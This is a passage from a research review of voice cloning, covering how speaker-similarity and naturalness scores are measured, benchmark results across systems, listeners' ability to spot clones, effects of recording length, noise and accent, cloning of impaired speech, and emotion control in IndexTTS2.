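The software averages this over all the pairs, and a lower score means a closer match. Two slices that differ by 0.5 in two coefficients and agree in all the others give 4.34 × √(2 × 0.5) = 4.34 dB. The measure largely leaves out pitch. Any difference in the reading raises the score, so even two recordings of the same person reading the same sentence would not score zero. The measure also can't be used on most of what a clone says, because there is no recording of the person saying it.

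A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings of audio clips, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In a naturalness test, they rate how human each clip sounds. In a similarity test, they hear the clone beside a real recording and rate how alike the two speakers are. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of rating in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*. Clones from the company ElevenLabs scored about as well as human speech, while two open systems, StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2, scored lower. Ratings also fell when the researchers reduced the variation in pitch, so listeners evidently respond to prosody as well as timbre.

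A synthetic voice can get good ratings and still not pass for human. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) looked at claims of "human parity" based on comparison tests, in which listeners say how much better one clip is than another. Systems that had reached parity in these tests often failed when listeners had to decide whether a clip came from a person or a machine. The choice of human recording also affects the result, because a monotonous reader is easy to match.

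### Why a SIM score means little alone

In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) scored the same clones with three speaker encoders. Clones from the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS averaged 0.68 with ECAPA-TDNN, 0.94 with a WavLM-based encoder and 0.84 with Resemblyzer. (Clones of patients after tongue surgery likewise scored from 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the encoder.) Each encoder spreads speakers out differently, so 0.84 may be a high score on one and poor on another.

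The ranking of systems can also change with the encoder. A system called IndexTTS2 narrowly beat the same Qwen model on ECAPA-TDNN, 0.70 to 0.68, but lost on WavLM, 0.89 to 0.94. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared three systems and found that two of its encoders gave them very similar scores, in an order that kept changing.

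Interpreting a clone's score therefore requires two other scores from the same encoder: one comparing the person's own recordings with each other, and one comparing other people with that person. If two recordings of a woman score 0.75 and she and her sister score 0.55, a clone at 0.70 is three quarters of the way from the sister's score to the woman's own. If a different encoder scored the sisters at 0.72, a clone at 0.70 would be a failure because it would score lower than the sister.

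Published work gives some idea of both limits. Barrington and colleagues used an encoder called TitaNet to find, for each of their 220 speakers, the person in the group who sounded most similar. These pairs of different people had an average SIM of 0.6. Two real recordings of the same person score well below 1, because a person's voice varies from one sentence to the next. On the most widely used English test, such pairs average 0.734, but that figure comes from a different encoder, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

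Likeness scores also depend on which recordings the clone is compared with. Mikheev and colleagues compared each clone first with the single reference clip used to make it, and then with the average embedding of four clips of the speaker. With the WavLM encoder, their own model scored 0.944 on the first comparison and the larger Qwen3-TTS scored 0.938, but both scored 0.951 on the second. Their model's lead probably came partly from copying features of the reference clip that were absent from the speaker's other clips, and the researchers describe it as imitating the "acoustic quirks" of the reference.

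### When clones outscore real recordings

Most developers use Seed-TTS-eval, a test that the Chinese company ByteDance released with its Seed-TTS model in 2024. It contains 1,088 English samples from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and 2,020 Chinese samples from the DiDiSpeech collection, according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026). Each sample pairs a reference recording with a sentence for the clone to speak in the same language. According to *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), the recording lasts about three seconds and must be new to the model, and a fixed speech recogniser and a fixed WavLM encoder score the results. The test also includes a set of harder Chinese sentences.

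In the table below, the scores for real recordings come from Xiang and colleagues, those for VoxCPM2 from *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), and those for Confucius4-TTS from its own report. The rest come from *FireRedTTS3* (2026), a report on another cloning system.

| | English WER | English SIM | Chinese CER | Chinese SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.26% | 0.755 |
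| F5-TTS | 2.00% | 0.670 | 1.53% | 0.760 |
| Confucius4-TTS | 1.49% | 0.700 | 0.94% | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23% | 0.717 | 1.22% | 0.770 |
| CosyVoice 3 (1.5B) | 2.22% | 0.720 | 1.12% | 0.781 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.97% | 0.795 |
| Seed-TTS | 2.25% | 0.762 | 1.12% | 0.796 |
| dots.tts | 1.80% | 0.770 | 0.97% | 0.804 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because papers report different error rates for the same system. For one version of Qwen3-TTS, Xiang and colleagues list a Chinese error rate of 0.77%, while *FireRedTTS3* lists 1.22%. Even the error rate for real recordings depends on the speech recogniser. *BareWave* (2026), which used its own transcription set-up, reports an English error rate of 1.86% for them instead of 2.14%.

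All seven systems score higher than the real recordings on similarity in Chinese, and three do in English. This can happen because the score for real recordings compares the reference clip with another clip of the same speaker, who may have been further from the microphone or more tired in the second one. A clone is based only on the reference clip and tends to copy its echo and mood along with the voice, so it can be closer to that clip than another real recording of the speaker is.

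Confucius4-TTS can work from a speaker encoder alone, which gave the score in the table, or it can continue the reference recording as VALL-E does. Continuing the recording raised English similarity from 0.700 to 0.715, and raised it in all 11 languages of a second test. These gains offer some support for the idea that copying the clip as a whole improves the score, although a fuller copy may also capture more of how the person sounds.

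A model that matches the real recordings' score has thus closed the gap as far as this encoder can measure it. This is strong evidence that the timbre is about right, but weak evidence about rhythm, which Carbonneau and colleagues found that common speaker embeddings neglect. The score also becomes less informative once developers train for it. Xiang and colleagues rewarded their model for embedding similarity, and a model trained that way could learn to raise its similarity scores through changes that no listener would notice.

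A clone can have a lower error rate than real speech because its speech is clearer than the person's. Mikheev and colleagues attribute the very low error rates of Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2 to a clean, studio-like voice that sounds less like the actual speaker. Human listeners also understood clones better than the original speakers against background noise, according to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. The advantage held for elderly listeners, for Americans listening to British accents, and when the audio passed through a filter that imitates a cochlear implant.

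Automatic estimates of naturalness have the same weakness. *BareWave* reports that UTMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings, gave the real English recordings in Seed-TTS-eval 3.53 and speech from a version of F5-TTS 3.83. The real recordings come from Common Voice, whose volunteers used whatever microphone they had, so poor recording quality probably lowered the score. On audiobook recordings, the real speech and the F5-TTS version both scored 4.10.

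### Do the scores agree with listeners?

Speaker encoders are trained to detect whether two clips come from the same person, and they are much less reliable at judging how alike two voices are. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, played pairs of real German male voices to 94 people and correlated each person's ratings with the encoder's cosine similarity. The typical correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Any one person's ratings are somewhat erratic, so the average of many listeners might have followed the score more closely.

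Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, tested whether a better encoder would match listeners' judgements of similarity more closely. They trained five kinds of network in seven ways each and compared the networks' scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. An encoder's accuracy at recognising speakers was almost unrelated to its agreement with listeners (a correlation of 0.07).

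Agreement with listeners depended on how the encoder was trained. Correlations were lowest, from 0.08 to 0.30, for encoders trained to sort clips into a fixed list of speakers. They reached 0.40 to 0.50 for encoders trained to match a clip to the average of the same speaker's other clips. Training by sorting rewards the use of every difference between voices, while people seem to compare voices along only a few dimensions. When the researchers cut the worst encoder's embeddings from 192 numbers to three, its correlation with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but it became bad at telling people apart.

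This experiment used real voices and excluded pairs of clips from the same speaker, on which encoders do well. It is still relevant to clones, because choosing between systems that score 0.76 and 0.77 requires measuring degrees of likeness, which encoders do badly.

Zhong and colleagues recorded two Scottish and two Australian speakers, cloned their voices with F5-TTS and MaskGCT, and asked listeners from the same region as each speaker to compare each clone with a real recording of the same sentence. The clones' average similarity ratings, between 2.2 and 3.6, fell short of a perfect match. The listeners' ratings also barely correlated with the scores from two speaker encoders (−0.11 and 0.05). The test covered only four voices and used recordings processed with noise-removal software, so it may not be representative.

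The listeners in that test also had trouble separating the speaker from the accent. Zhong and colleagues told them to judge the two independently and excluded anyone who nearly always gave both the same rating, yet the ratings still correlated at 0.71. A wrong vowel apparently makes the voice sound like another person's to someone from the same region.

### What strangers hear

Barrington and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips came from the same person, instead of having them rate likeness on a scale. ElevenLabs made each clone from the speaker's answers to just two prompts. The median listener answered "same person" on 83% of trials that paired a clone with its original, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two similar speakers. Consistency fell more sharply, with 59% of listeners accepting every real pair but only 27% accepting every pair that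 included a clone. The researchers had not told listeners that some voices were artificial.

Listeners accepted two clones of the same person as one voice even more often than two real clips. At least three quarters of listeners accepted all the clone pairs, whereas a quarter of listeners rejected about one in seven or more of the real pairs. A clone seems to vary less than the person's real voice, which makes it easier to recognise as one voice but also means it reproduces less of the person's natural variation.

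In the naturalness test, listeners identified clones as artificial 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, the median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones, and 83% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it.

Clones did better in a study by Lavan and colleagues, who gave ElevenLabs about four minutes of read speech from each of 40 speakers. Fifty British listeners then judged whether the clones and real recordings were human or artificial. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human.

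To separate real ability from a general tendency to answer "human", the researchers calculated a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

d′ = z(real voices called human) − z(clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here 62% becomes 0.31 and 58% becomes 0.20, so d′ is about 0.1. A d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell real voices from clones, and a listener who called 69% of real voices and 31% of clones human would score about 1. In a repeat with 50 new listeners, the percentages were 72% and 70%, and d′ was 0.13.

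The same calculation on Barrington and colleagues' averages gives about 0.7. Much of the difference may come from how the clips were prepared. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the clips, real and cloned, and regenerated any clone with an obvious fault. They reasoned that someone who wanted to deceive people would also choose the best output. But the cleaning removed some of what makes real speech sound real, and all the clips were read sentences, which Barrington and colleagues' listeners also found hard to judge. Lavan and colleagues' clones were also made from more recorded material.

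The percentages also depend on which other voices are in the test, because good clones made people doubt real speakers. Listeners called 62% of the real recordings human when they heard them alongside clones, but 81% of the same recordings when the artificial voices were generic ones that were easier to spot.

### Listening tests since 2024

Both studies used the ElevenLabs systems of 2024, and newer listening tests are smaller or measure different things. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 young adults classify voices, and the participants did somewhat better than chance. The clips came from Lavan and colleagues' study, so the result doesn't show how people would do with newer systems. Listeners' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

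In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested clones from GPT-SoVITS, a free cloning program, on 30 Mandarin speakers. The listeners were poor at recognising the clones, and 12 minutes of training with labelled examples barely helped. After the training, their brain activity differed between human and cloned speech, so their brains were registering differences that the listeners could not yet use to tell them apart.

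A harder test is to compare the clone with a real recording of the same words. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) did this with speech from meetings and asked listeners to pick the real clip. Listeners chose Qwen3-TTS clones in 27% to 36% of pairs, depending on whether the model received a transcribed recording or only an embedding. If they couldn't tell the clones from the real clips, they would have chosen the clones about 50% of the time. They chose clones from three older open systems, Chatterbox, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, in 9%, 6% and 1% of pairs. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three listeners, all from the same workplace, but the gap between Qwen3-TTS and the older systems is large.

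Listeners could identify the clones partly because they lacked the sound of other people talking in the background, as in real meetings. The listeners also noticed missing breaths and an overly steady pace, where real speakers speed up and slow down within a sentence. Lavan and colleagues' cleaned sentences would have hidden most of these clues.

Baroudi and colleagues also tried to replace their listeners with an automatic score. They started with 18 measures, kept the 13 that followed the listeners' choices in a second session with new pairs of clips, and combined them. On the meeting recordings, this score ranked XTTS-v2 first, although its clones had fooled the listeners in only 6% of pairs.

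Clones of some speakers now sound more human than real recordings of them. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 non-native English speakers in the United States and cloned them with ElevenLabs V3, Chatterbox and XTTS. The 177 raters, all Americans who spoke only English, found the clones more humanlike, authoritative and warm than the real recordings. The average warmth rating was 2.8 out of 5 for the clones and 2.4 for the recordings. Lavan and colleagues had found no such effect on realness, perhaps because their speakers were mostly British and American. Zhou and colleagues' clones also sounded more like native speakers, and raters may have counted that as sounding human, in which case the clones were rated more natural because they were less like the people they copied.

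### Listeners who know the voice

In nearly all of these tests, the listeners had never heard the speaker. *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* reports that most earlier studies found people identify familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, five to ten minutes of practice with a voice was enough to help. A friend can compare a clone with years of the person's real speech, rather than the few seconds a stranger hears.

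People hear their own voices more than anyone else does. In the study that Zhong and colleagues cite, people reached 87% accuracy with their own voices, well above the 61% to 67% that strangers reached in Barrington and colleagues' naturalness test. The two tests used different clones and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Owners are also unusual judges because they normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, so even a genuine recording can sound wrong to them.

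A friend's judgement avoids that difficulty. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Of these people, 47 rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones lower than the recordings on these traits, or about the same. They liked a clone better the more it resembled the speaker.

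The researchers suggest that cloning models pull voices towards accents and styles that listeners generally prefer. A stranger hears a pleasant voice and cannot tell what has changed, but a friend can. Strangers' ratings may therefore go up as the clone becomes less like the person, which makes them a poor guide for someone who wants a clone for talking to family and friends.

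## What recording does a good clone need, and whose voices come out worse?

A few seconds of speech are enough to make a clone, but a longer recording usually makes a better one. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) recommends 20 to 30 seconds for its Turkish system, although the system accepts three seconds. Apple asks users of Personal Voice for 10 phrases. These minimums don't show how much speech a system can use before more stops improving the clone.

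### How much speech is enough

A clone's likeness improves sharply over the first few seconds of reference audio. In *Rhythm-TTS* (2025), lengthening the recording from one second to three raised speaker similarity from 0.37 to 0.51, and two more seconds added nothing. Mikheev and colleagues found that similarity dropped sharply below two seconds and levelled off at four. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' average similarity rating was only slightly higher for eight-second references (4.03 out of 5) than for two-second ones (3.87), with a margin of error of about 0.1 on each.

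In other experiments, likeness kept improving at longer recording lengths. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, cut clips of three lengths from YouTube recordings. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, took increasingly longer excerpts from one recording of each of 30 speakers. Saygili and colleagues tested four speakers.

| System | Source | 1 s | 3 s | 5–6 s | 10–12 s | 20–30 s |
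|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm-TTS | *Rhythm-TTS* | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 | | |
| Qwen3-TTS | Turetzky and Adi | | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | |
| F5-TTS | Turetzky and Adi | | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | |
| Chatterbox | Turetzky and Adi | | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | |
| RSE-TTS | Ma and colleagues | | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alania-2 | Saygili and colleagues | | | 0.56 | | 0.64–0.67 |

Scores from different sources are not comparable, because the speakers and encoders differ. But the three studies that found continuing gains as the reference got longer all compared each clone with a recording of the person other than the reference. A longer reference contains more of the person's speech sounds and pitch range, which should help most when the clone has to resemble speech outside that reference.

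The benefit of a longer recording also depends on the system. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models and found that gains generally flattened after 8 to 12 seconds. CosyVoice 2 kept improving beyond that, while StyleTTS2 hardly improved at all. RSE-TTS benefits from long recordings even though it compresses each into eight lists of 768 numbers. That is 24 times as many numbers as in Google's 2018 speaker embedding, which leaves more room for detail.

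Capturing a person's manner of speaking takes a much longer recording. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested reference recordings from 30 seconds to 30 minutes long. The similarity score stayed about the same, partly because a separate encoder supplied the timbre. But with longer recordings, the clones' pace, emphasis and melody came closer to the speaker's own, and the match was generally best at around 10 minutes. Most systems can't use a recording that long. Alania-2, for example, got 47% of characters wrong with a 60-second reference and 90% with a 120-second one.

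### What is on the recording

Two clips of the same length from the same recording can give quite different results. Turetzky and Adi took three-second clips from a 30-second stretch of speech and found the best ones by generating test sentences from each. Compared with a random clip, the best clip lowered the word error rate by about a third for Qwen3-TTS and by half for F5-TTS. Picking the clip with the highest sound-quality score from UTMOS, the automatic rater, gave only part of this gain and did not improve likeness.

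Background noise can make a clone drop words. Alania-2 skipped 29% to 49% of the words when the noise was 12 decibels below the speech, or about a sixteenth of its power. *Towards Real-world Environment-aware Zero-shot Text-to-speech Synthesis via Disentangled Audio Infilling* (2026) reports that noise and echo made F5-TTS both less intelligible and less like the speaker. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, about half the models made no more word errors than usual when the reference contained sounds such as a car or a cafeteria, though a second voice in the background harmed all of them.

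Denoising a recording before cloning can improve the sound quality but make the clone less like the speaker. Xiang and colleagues tested commercial systems on real recordings with noise, echo or telephone-like sound, with denoising on and off. For echoing recordings, MiniMax's denoising raised the estimated sound quality from 3.07 to 3.34 out of 5 but lowered speaker similarity from 0.62 to 0.57. Across two companies and three kinds of recording, denoising lowered similarity in five of six cases. Some of that drop may come from removing the noise or echo rather than from a poorer match to the voice, because the researchers could compare the clones only with the damaged recordings. Mikheev and colleagues found that denoising helped with noisy references but could slightly reduce likeness with clean ones, so a good studio recording is better used without it.

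Telephone-like recordings were harder to repair. The best systems reached a sound quality of about 4 from noisy or echoing recordings, but none exceeded 3.5 from telephone-like ones. Removing an unwanted sound is probably easier than restoring frequencies missing from the recording.

Matching the microphone and room may matter more than using a longer recording. Saygili and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 78 seconds of one speaker and got a similarity of 0.72, but 580 seconds of the same speaker gave only 0.68. They suspect the shorter recording better matched their test session, though this is a single case.

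Systems that continue the reference recording, as VALL-E does, also need an accurate transcript. Given a wrong transcript, Alania-2 skipped about half of every text, presumably because it could not identify where the recorded words ended and the new ones began. When its developers switched to using the audio alone, the share of words skipped fell from 21.9% to 1.7% with no loss of likeness. A correct transcript can still help, because a model can get more information about a speaker from a vowel if it can identify which vowel it is. When Ma and colleagues reversed the order of the transcript, similarity fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

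A clone also picks up the speaking style of the recording. Ma and colleagues used recordings of people reading the same passage normally, fast, slowly and at a high pitch. New sentences cloned from the slow recordings were 13% longer than those cloned from the normal ones, and the high-pitched recordings raised the pitch by six semitones. Someone who reads a script carefully will therefore tend to get a clone that sounds like careful reading. Spontaneous speech contains more of a person's own habits, but it is harder to transcribe and imitate, and developers test it less. According to *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), the usual benchmarks take their reference recordings from a single collection of read speech.

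### Why clones drift towards common voices

Three seconds of speech may contain only eight or ten words, so many of the speaker's vowels never occur. The model has to fill them in from its training data, and it is most likely to use the most common pronunciation there. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) reports that text-to-speech systems tend to produce American and British accents, which dominate the usual datasets. The collections with reliable labels for other accents hold only 10 to 50 hours each. Some accents have so few recorded speakers that a model can hardly separate the accent from those speakers' timbre.

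Kukanov and Chai (2026), in *Singlish, Can or Not?*, found that Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 kept the timbre of people speaking Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, but shifted their accent towards generic English. They then fine-tuned both models on 50 Singlish speakers and tested them on 42 others, using an accent-recognition network to compare each clone with a real recording of the same sentence. Similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Chatterbox and from 0.52 to 0.55 for CosyVoice 3, so the models had learned something about the accent and not just about those 50 people. No panel of Singaporean listeners confirmed the improvement.

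Some models do copy a speaker's accent along with the timbre. Yang and Hansen (2026) describe such models in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* and present a way to remove the accent.

Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, for accent bias. They cloned the voices of speakers with African, American, Australian, British and Indian accents. 250 online raters, each with the same broad accent as the speakers they heard, compared the clones with the original recordings without knowing which was which. On average, they rated accent accuracy at 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs, on a scale up to 100%.

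Neither service did markedly worse on any of the five accents. This is evidence against a large gap, but the categories were broad. "African" included speakers from Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa, so a rater might not have known a particular speaker's accent well.

The researchers also had 26 people listen to clones of their own voices, made from a one-minute reading. Eight said Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs did better, though some participants said it exaggerated their accent. A few liked the diluted accent of their Speechify clone and thought of using the clone for presentations.

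The inequality was much clearer in the services' ready-made voices. All raters agreed that ElevenLabs' American voices sounded American, but only 12% agreed with the label on its Indian voices, 10% on its African ones and none on its Australian ones. The interviews took place in 2024, so both companies' current models may behave differently.

### Other languages and ages

Many systems do not support less widely served languages. Of the 16 languages in Xiang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-TTS lacked six, including Arabic, Vietnamese and Tagalog. A supported language can still come out poorly. In Tagalog, ElevenLabs v3 had a word error rate of 12.8%, about twice MiniMax's 6.4%. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between systems in the same language. Every system made many errors in French, a widely served language, which suggests that the test material or the speech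 recogniser partly caused them.

Developers who lack good recordings may also train their models on synthetic speech. Saygili and colleagues collected 9,216 hours of Turkish recordings from YouTube, but only 1,772 hours were good enough to use. They added synthetic speech, which makes up 90% of the training data for their model, Alania-2, so the model inherits the prosody and faults of the system that generated that speech. When Alania-2 spoke Turkish in a voice cloned from an English recording, its similarity score was 0.41, compared with 0.64 for a larger model.

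There is little evidence on how well voice cloning works for children and older people. The youngest age group in *RVCBench* is under 20 and the oldest is over 30, so we can learn little from its results about cloning the voice of a six-year-old or an 80-year-old. A model trained mostly on middle-aged adults might make a child sound older and an old person sound younger, but this is only a prediction.

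### When the recorded speech is already impaired

Dysarthria is speech made unclear by weak or poorly controlled muscles. A faithful copy of dysarthric speech would be just as hard to understand, so a useful clone has to keep the speaker's identity and drop the impairment. The drift towards common voices can help here.

M, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, used F5-TTS to clone the voices of eight people with dysarthria. For those with moderate or severe dysarthria, a speech recogniser transcribed the clones more accurately than the original recordings, while speaker similarity stayed fairly steady. They count this as a bias because they wanted realistic dysarthric speech for training recognisers, though someone who wants to be understood would see it as a benefit.

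Google designed a system with such speakers in mind. Biadsy, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Voice Transfer for TTS*, added three parts to an existing multilingual text-to-speech model:

1. A speaker encoder turns a reference recording of 1 to 15 seconds into a list of numbers.
2. A bottleneck limits what that list can express. In the simplest version, it contains 1,024 learned lists, b₁ to b₁₀₂₄, which act as basic voices. The software replaces the speaker's list with a blend of them, z = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄b₁₀₂₄, in which no weight w is negative and the weights add up to 1.
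3. Small extra layers, called adapters, feed the blend into the parts of the model that set the timing and sound of the speech.

The blend always lies between voices the model has learned. If no mixture of them produces slurring, the clone can't reproduce a speaker's slurring, while the text still determines the words. This would explain why the clone can keep something of the speaker's voice and yet speak clearly.

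*Restoring speaker voices with zero-shot cross-lingual voice transfer for TTS* (Biadsy and Chen, 2024) describes a Google test in which five people judged each of 500 pairs of clips, one real and one synthetic. On average, 76% said that both clips came from the same speaker, compared with 85% for real reference recordings. All the speakers had typical speech, so the test does not show how well the system preserves the identity of a speaker with impaired speech.

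Biadsy, Chen and colleagues also tested four bottlenecks on 16 people with severe dysarthria. SharedGST is the version described above. MultiGST makes a separate blend for each of seven layers. SegmentGST blends short segments of the recording and then averages them. VAE only keeps the lists of numbers within a smooth range, without using basic voices.

| Bottleneck | Word error rate, severe dysarthria | Judged the same speaker, typical English speech |
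|---|---|---|
| SharedGST | 2.7% | 48% |
| MultiGST | 3.4% | 58% |
| VAE | 5.6% | 68% |
| SegmentGST | 10.4% | 64% |

The two bottlenecks that gave the clearest speech from impaired recordings gave the poorest likeness for typical speakers. Tightly restricting the information taken from a voice seems to remove some of the speaker's identity along with the impairment. The researchers could not check likeness for the 16 speakers with impaired speech, who had no recordings from before their speech deteriorated.

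Two Google employees who have never had typical speech had clones of their voices rated for likeness. Dimitri Kanevsky has been profoundly deaf since early childhood and learned English using Russian phonetics. Ten people who work with him rated a clone made from 12 seconds of his speech at 8.1 out of 10. Aubrie Lee, who has muscular dystrophy, rated a clone made from 14 seconds of her own speech at 8 out of 10. These raters know the voices well, but two cases are too few to predict how good the likeness would be for other people.

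A clear clone also needs the right text. In *Re-Sonance*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) connected a speech recogniser, a language model that corrects its mistakes, and a synthetic voice, so that people with dysarthria could speak instead of typing. The system worked well for mild and moderate dysarthria. For severe cases, listeners rated the voice 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness but only 1.2 for intelligibility, because the recogniser got most of the words wrong.

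Some people cannot produce even a few seconds of recognisable words. An older method from the company VocaliD, described in *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), needs only the sounds they can still make. The software measures prosodic properties of these sounds and applies them to a large set of recordings by a donor with clear speech, so the result combines vocal traits of the recipient with the donor's articulation. The donor's accent is likely to carry over too, because the clear pronunciation comes from one person rather than from thousands of hours of other people's speech, as in Google's system.

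## How is the emotional tone of a cloned voice controlled?

A ten-second recording of someone reading calmly shows who is speaking, but not how that person sounds when furious or amused. People express the same emotion differently, and some shout when angry while others go quiet. The model has to infer how the speaker would sound, and its only examples of emotional speech come from the people in its training data.

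The new text doesn't determine the emotional tone either. Chen, Chen and Hirschberg (2024), in *EmoKnob*, point out that "To be or not to be" can express despair, contemplation, defiance or resignation. Many models tend to keep the manner of the reference recording instead of fitting the delivery to the new words. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, try to correct this in Qwen3-TTS through further training. A user who wants a particular emotion therefore needs a way to specify it.

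### Two ways to describe an emotion

The most common way to describe emotion is by category. Many systems use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and add "neutral". These labels are easy to understand, but "angry" covers both mild irritation and rage. *CETalk* (2026), a paper on animated faces, describes a set of scales as better suited to such differences and to gradual changes.

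An emotion can be described by its position on numerical scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to highly activated. If both run from −1 to 1, rage might have a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of 0.9, and irritation −0.4 and 0.3. The voice can also be set to any position between them. Fear would be close to rage on both scales, so researchers often add a third, dominance, which is high for rage and low for fear. *TRACE-EVC* (Zhang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) defines dominance as the sense of control.

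Few people would know which numbers to enter for "sarcastic", so developers often use the scales only internally. The model in *Alignment-Free Text-Audiobox for Voice Dubbing and Full-Duplex Dialogue Synthesis* (2026) learns from dialogues in which an emotion recogniser has estimated all three values for each speaker's turn. It takes these values as an extra input, so it can give a turn a different emotion from that of the reference recording and still keep the voice.

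### Taking the mood from the reference recording

The simplest control is to choose a reference recording in the right mood, since VALL-E and similar systems copy the mood along with the voice. The user needs a separate recording for each mood they want. Sarah Ezekiel's family had only eight seconds of usable tape, so they could not choose the mood this way.

Cloning systems do not reproduce all of the emotion in a recording. In *IndexTTS2*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 12 people record three sentences in a neutral tone and in each of Ekman's six emotions. Listeners then rated how well several cloning systems reproduced the emotion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five systems that take the voice and the emotion from the same recording scored between 2.7 and 3.4, with F5-TTS at 3.2. The researchers gave no rating for the real recordings, so it is unclear how high a perfect copy would have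 scored.

### A second recording for the emotion

IndexTTS2, from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, accepts two recordings. One supplies the voice, and the other, which can come from someone else, supplies only the emotion. The system works in four steps:

1. A speaker encoder computes a speaker embedding, s, from the first recording.
2. A second encoder computes an emotion embedding, m, from the second recording.
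3. A language model receives the sum s + m with the text, and generates tokens that settle the words and the delivery.
4. A flow-matching model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, taking the timbre from the first recording alone.

The difficulty is keeping the second speaker's voice out of m. Ordinary training would put it there, because the recordings in each training example all come from one speaker, so anything in m that identifies the speaker helps the model predict the right tokens.

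Zhou and colleagues prevent this with gradient reversal. They attach a classifier that predicts the speaker from m alone. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce its error, so it gets better at identifying speakers. But the software flips the sign of the adjustment before it reaches the emotion encoder. If raising one of the encoder's parameters slightly would lift the classifier's confidence in the right speaker from 60% to 65%, the reversed adjustment lowers that parameter.

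The encoder also has to help the language model predict the speech, so it can't simply output nothing. If L_tokens is the error in the predicted tokens and L_speaker is the classifier's error, the encoder in effect minimises

L_tokens − λL_speaker

where λ sets how much weight the classifier gets. The information that survives should be whatever improves the delivery without identifying the speaker, which is mainly emotion and rhythm.

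Good emotional recordings are scarce. Of Bilibili's 55,000 hours of speech, only 135 were high-quality emotional speech, from 361 people. Bilibili therefore trained the language model in three stages. The first stage used all the speech and no emotion embedding. In the second, the developers froze the speaker encoder and trained the emotion encoder on the 135 hours, with the classifier attached. In the third, they froze both encoders and trained the rest of the model on all the speech again to make it more robust.

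In the listening test with 12 speakers, IndexTTS2 scored 4.2 for emotion, compared with 3.4 for the best of the five rivals. Listeners also rated it closest to the speaker's voice. Without the special training strategy, its emotion score fell to 2.8. Intense emotion tends to slur the words, so the developers pass the language model's internal values to the flow-matching model along with its tokens. Without the internal values, the word error rate on the emotional sentences rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

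This method suits a user who can act the line or find someone who can. The second recording can convey shades of emotion that have no name, though IndexTTS2 reduces it to one emotion for the whole utterance. The clone also copies how the second recording expresses the emotion, so if the person being cloned goes quiet when angry but the recording contains shouting, the clone will probably shout.

For users without a second recording, IndexTTS2 stores average embeddings for its seven states. A small language model reads a description of the emotion, or just the text itself, and divides 100% among them. A result of 70% sadness and 30% anger gives

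m = 0.7 m_sad + 0.3 m_angry

Listeners rated the emotion in this mode at 3.8, compared with 3.3 for CosyVoice 2 with the same kind of written control. The test sentences differed from those used for the recordings, so the drop from 4.2 to 3.8 only roughly indicates what the user gives up.

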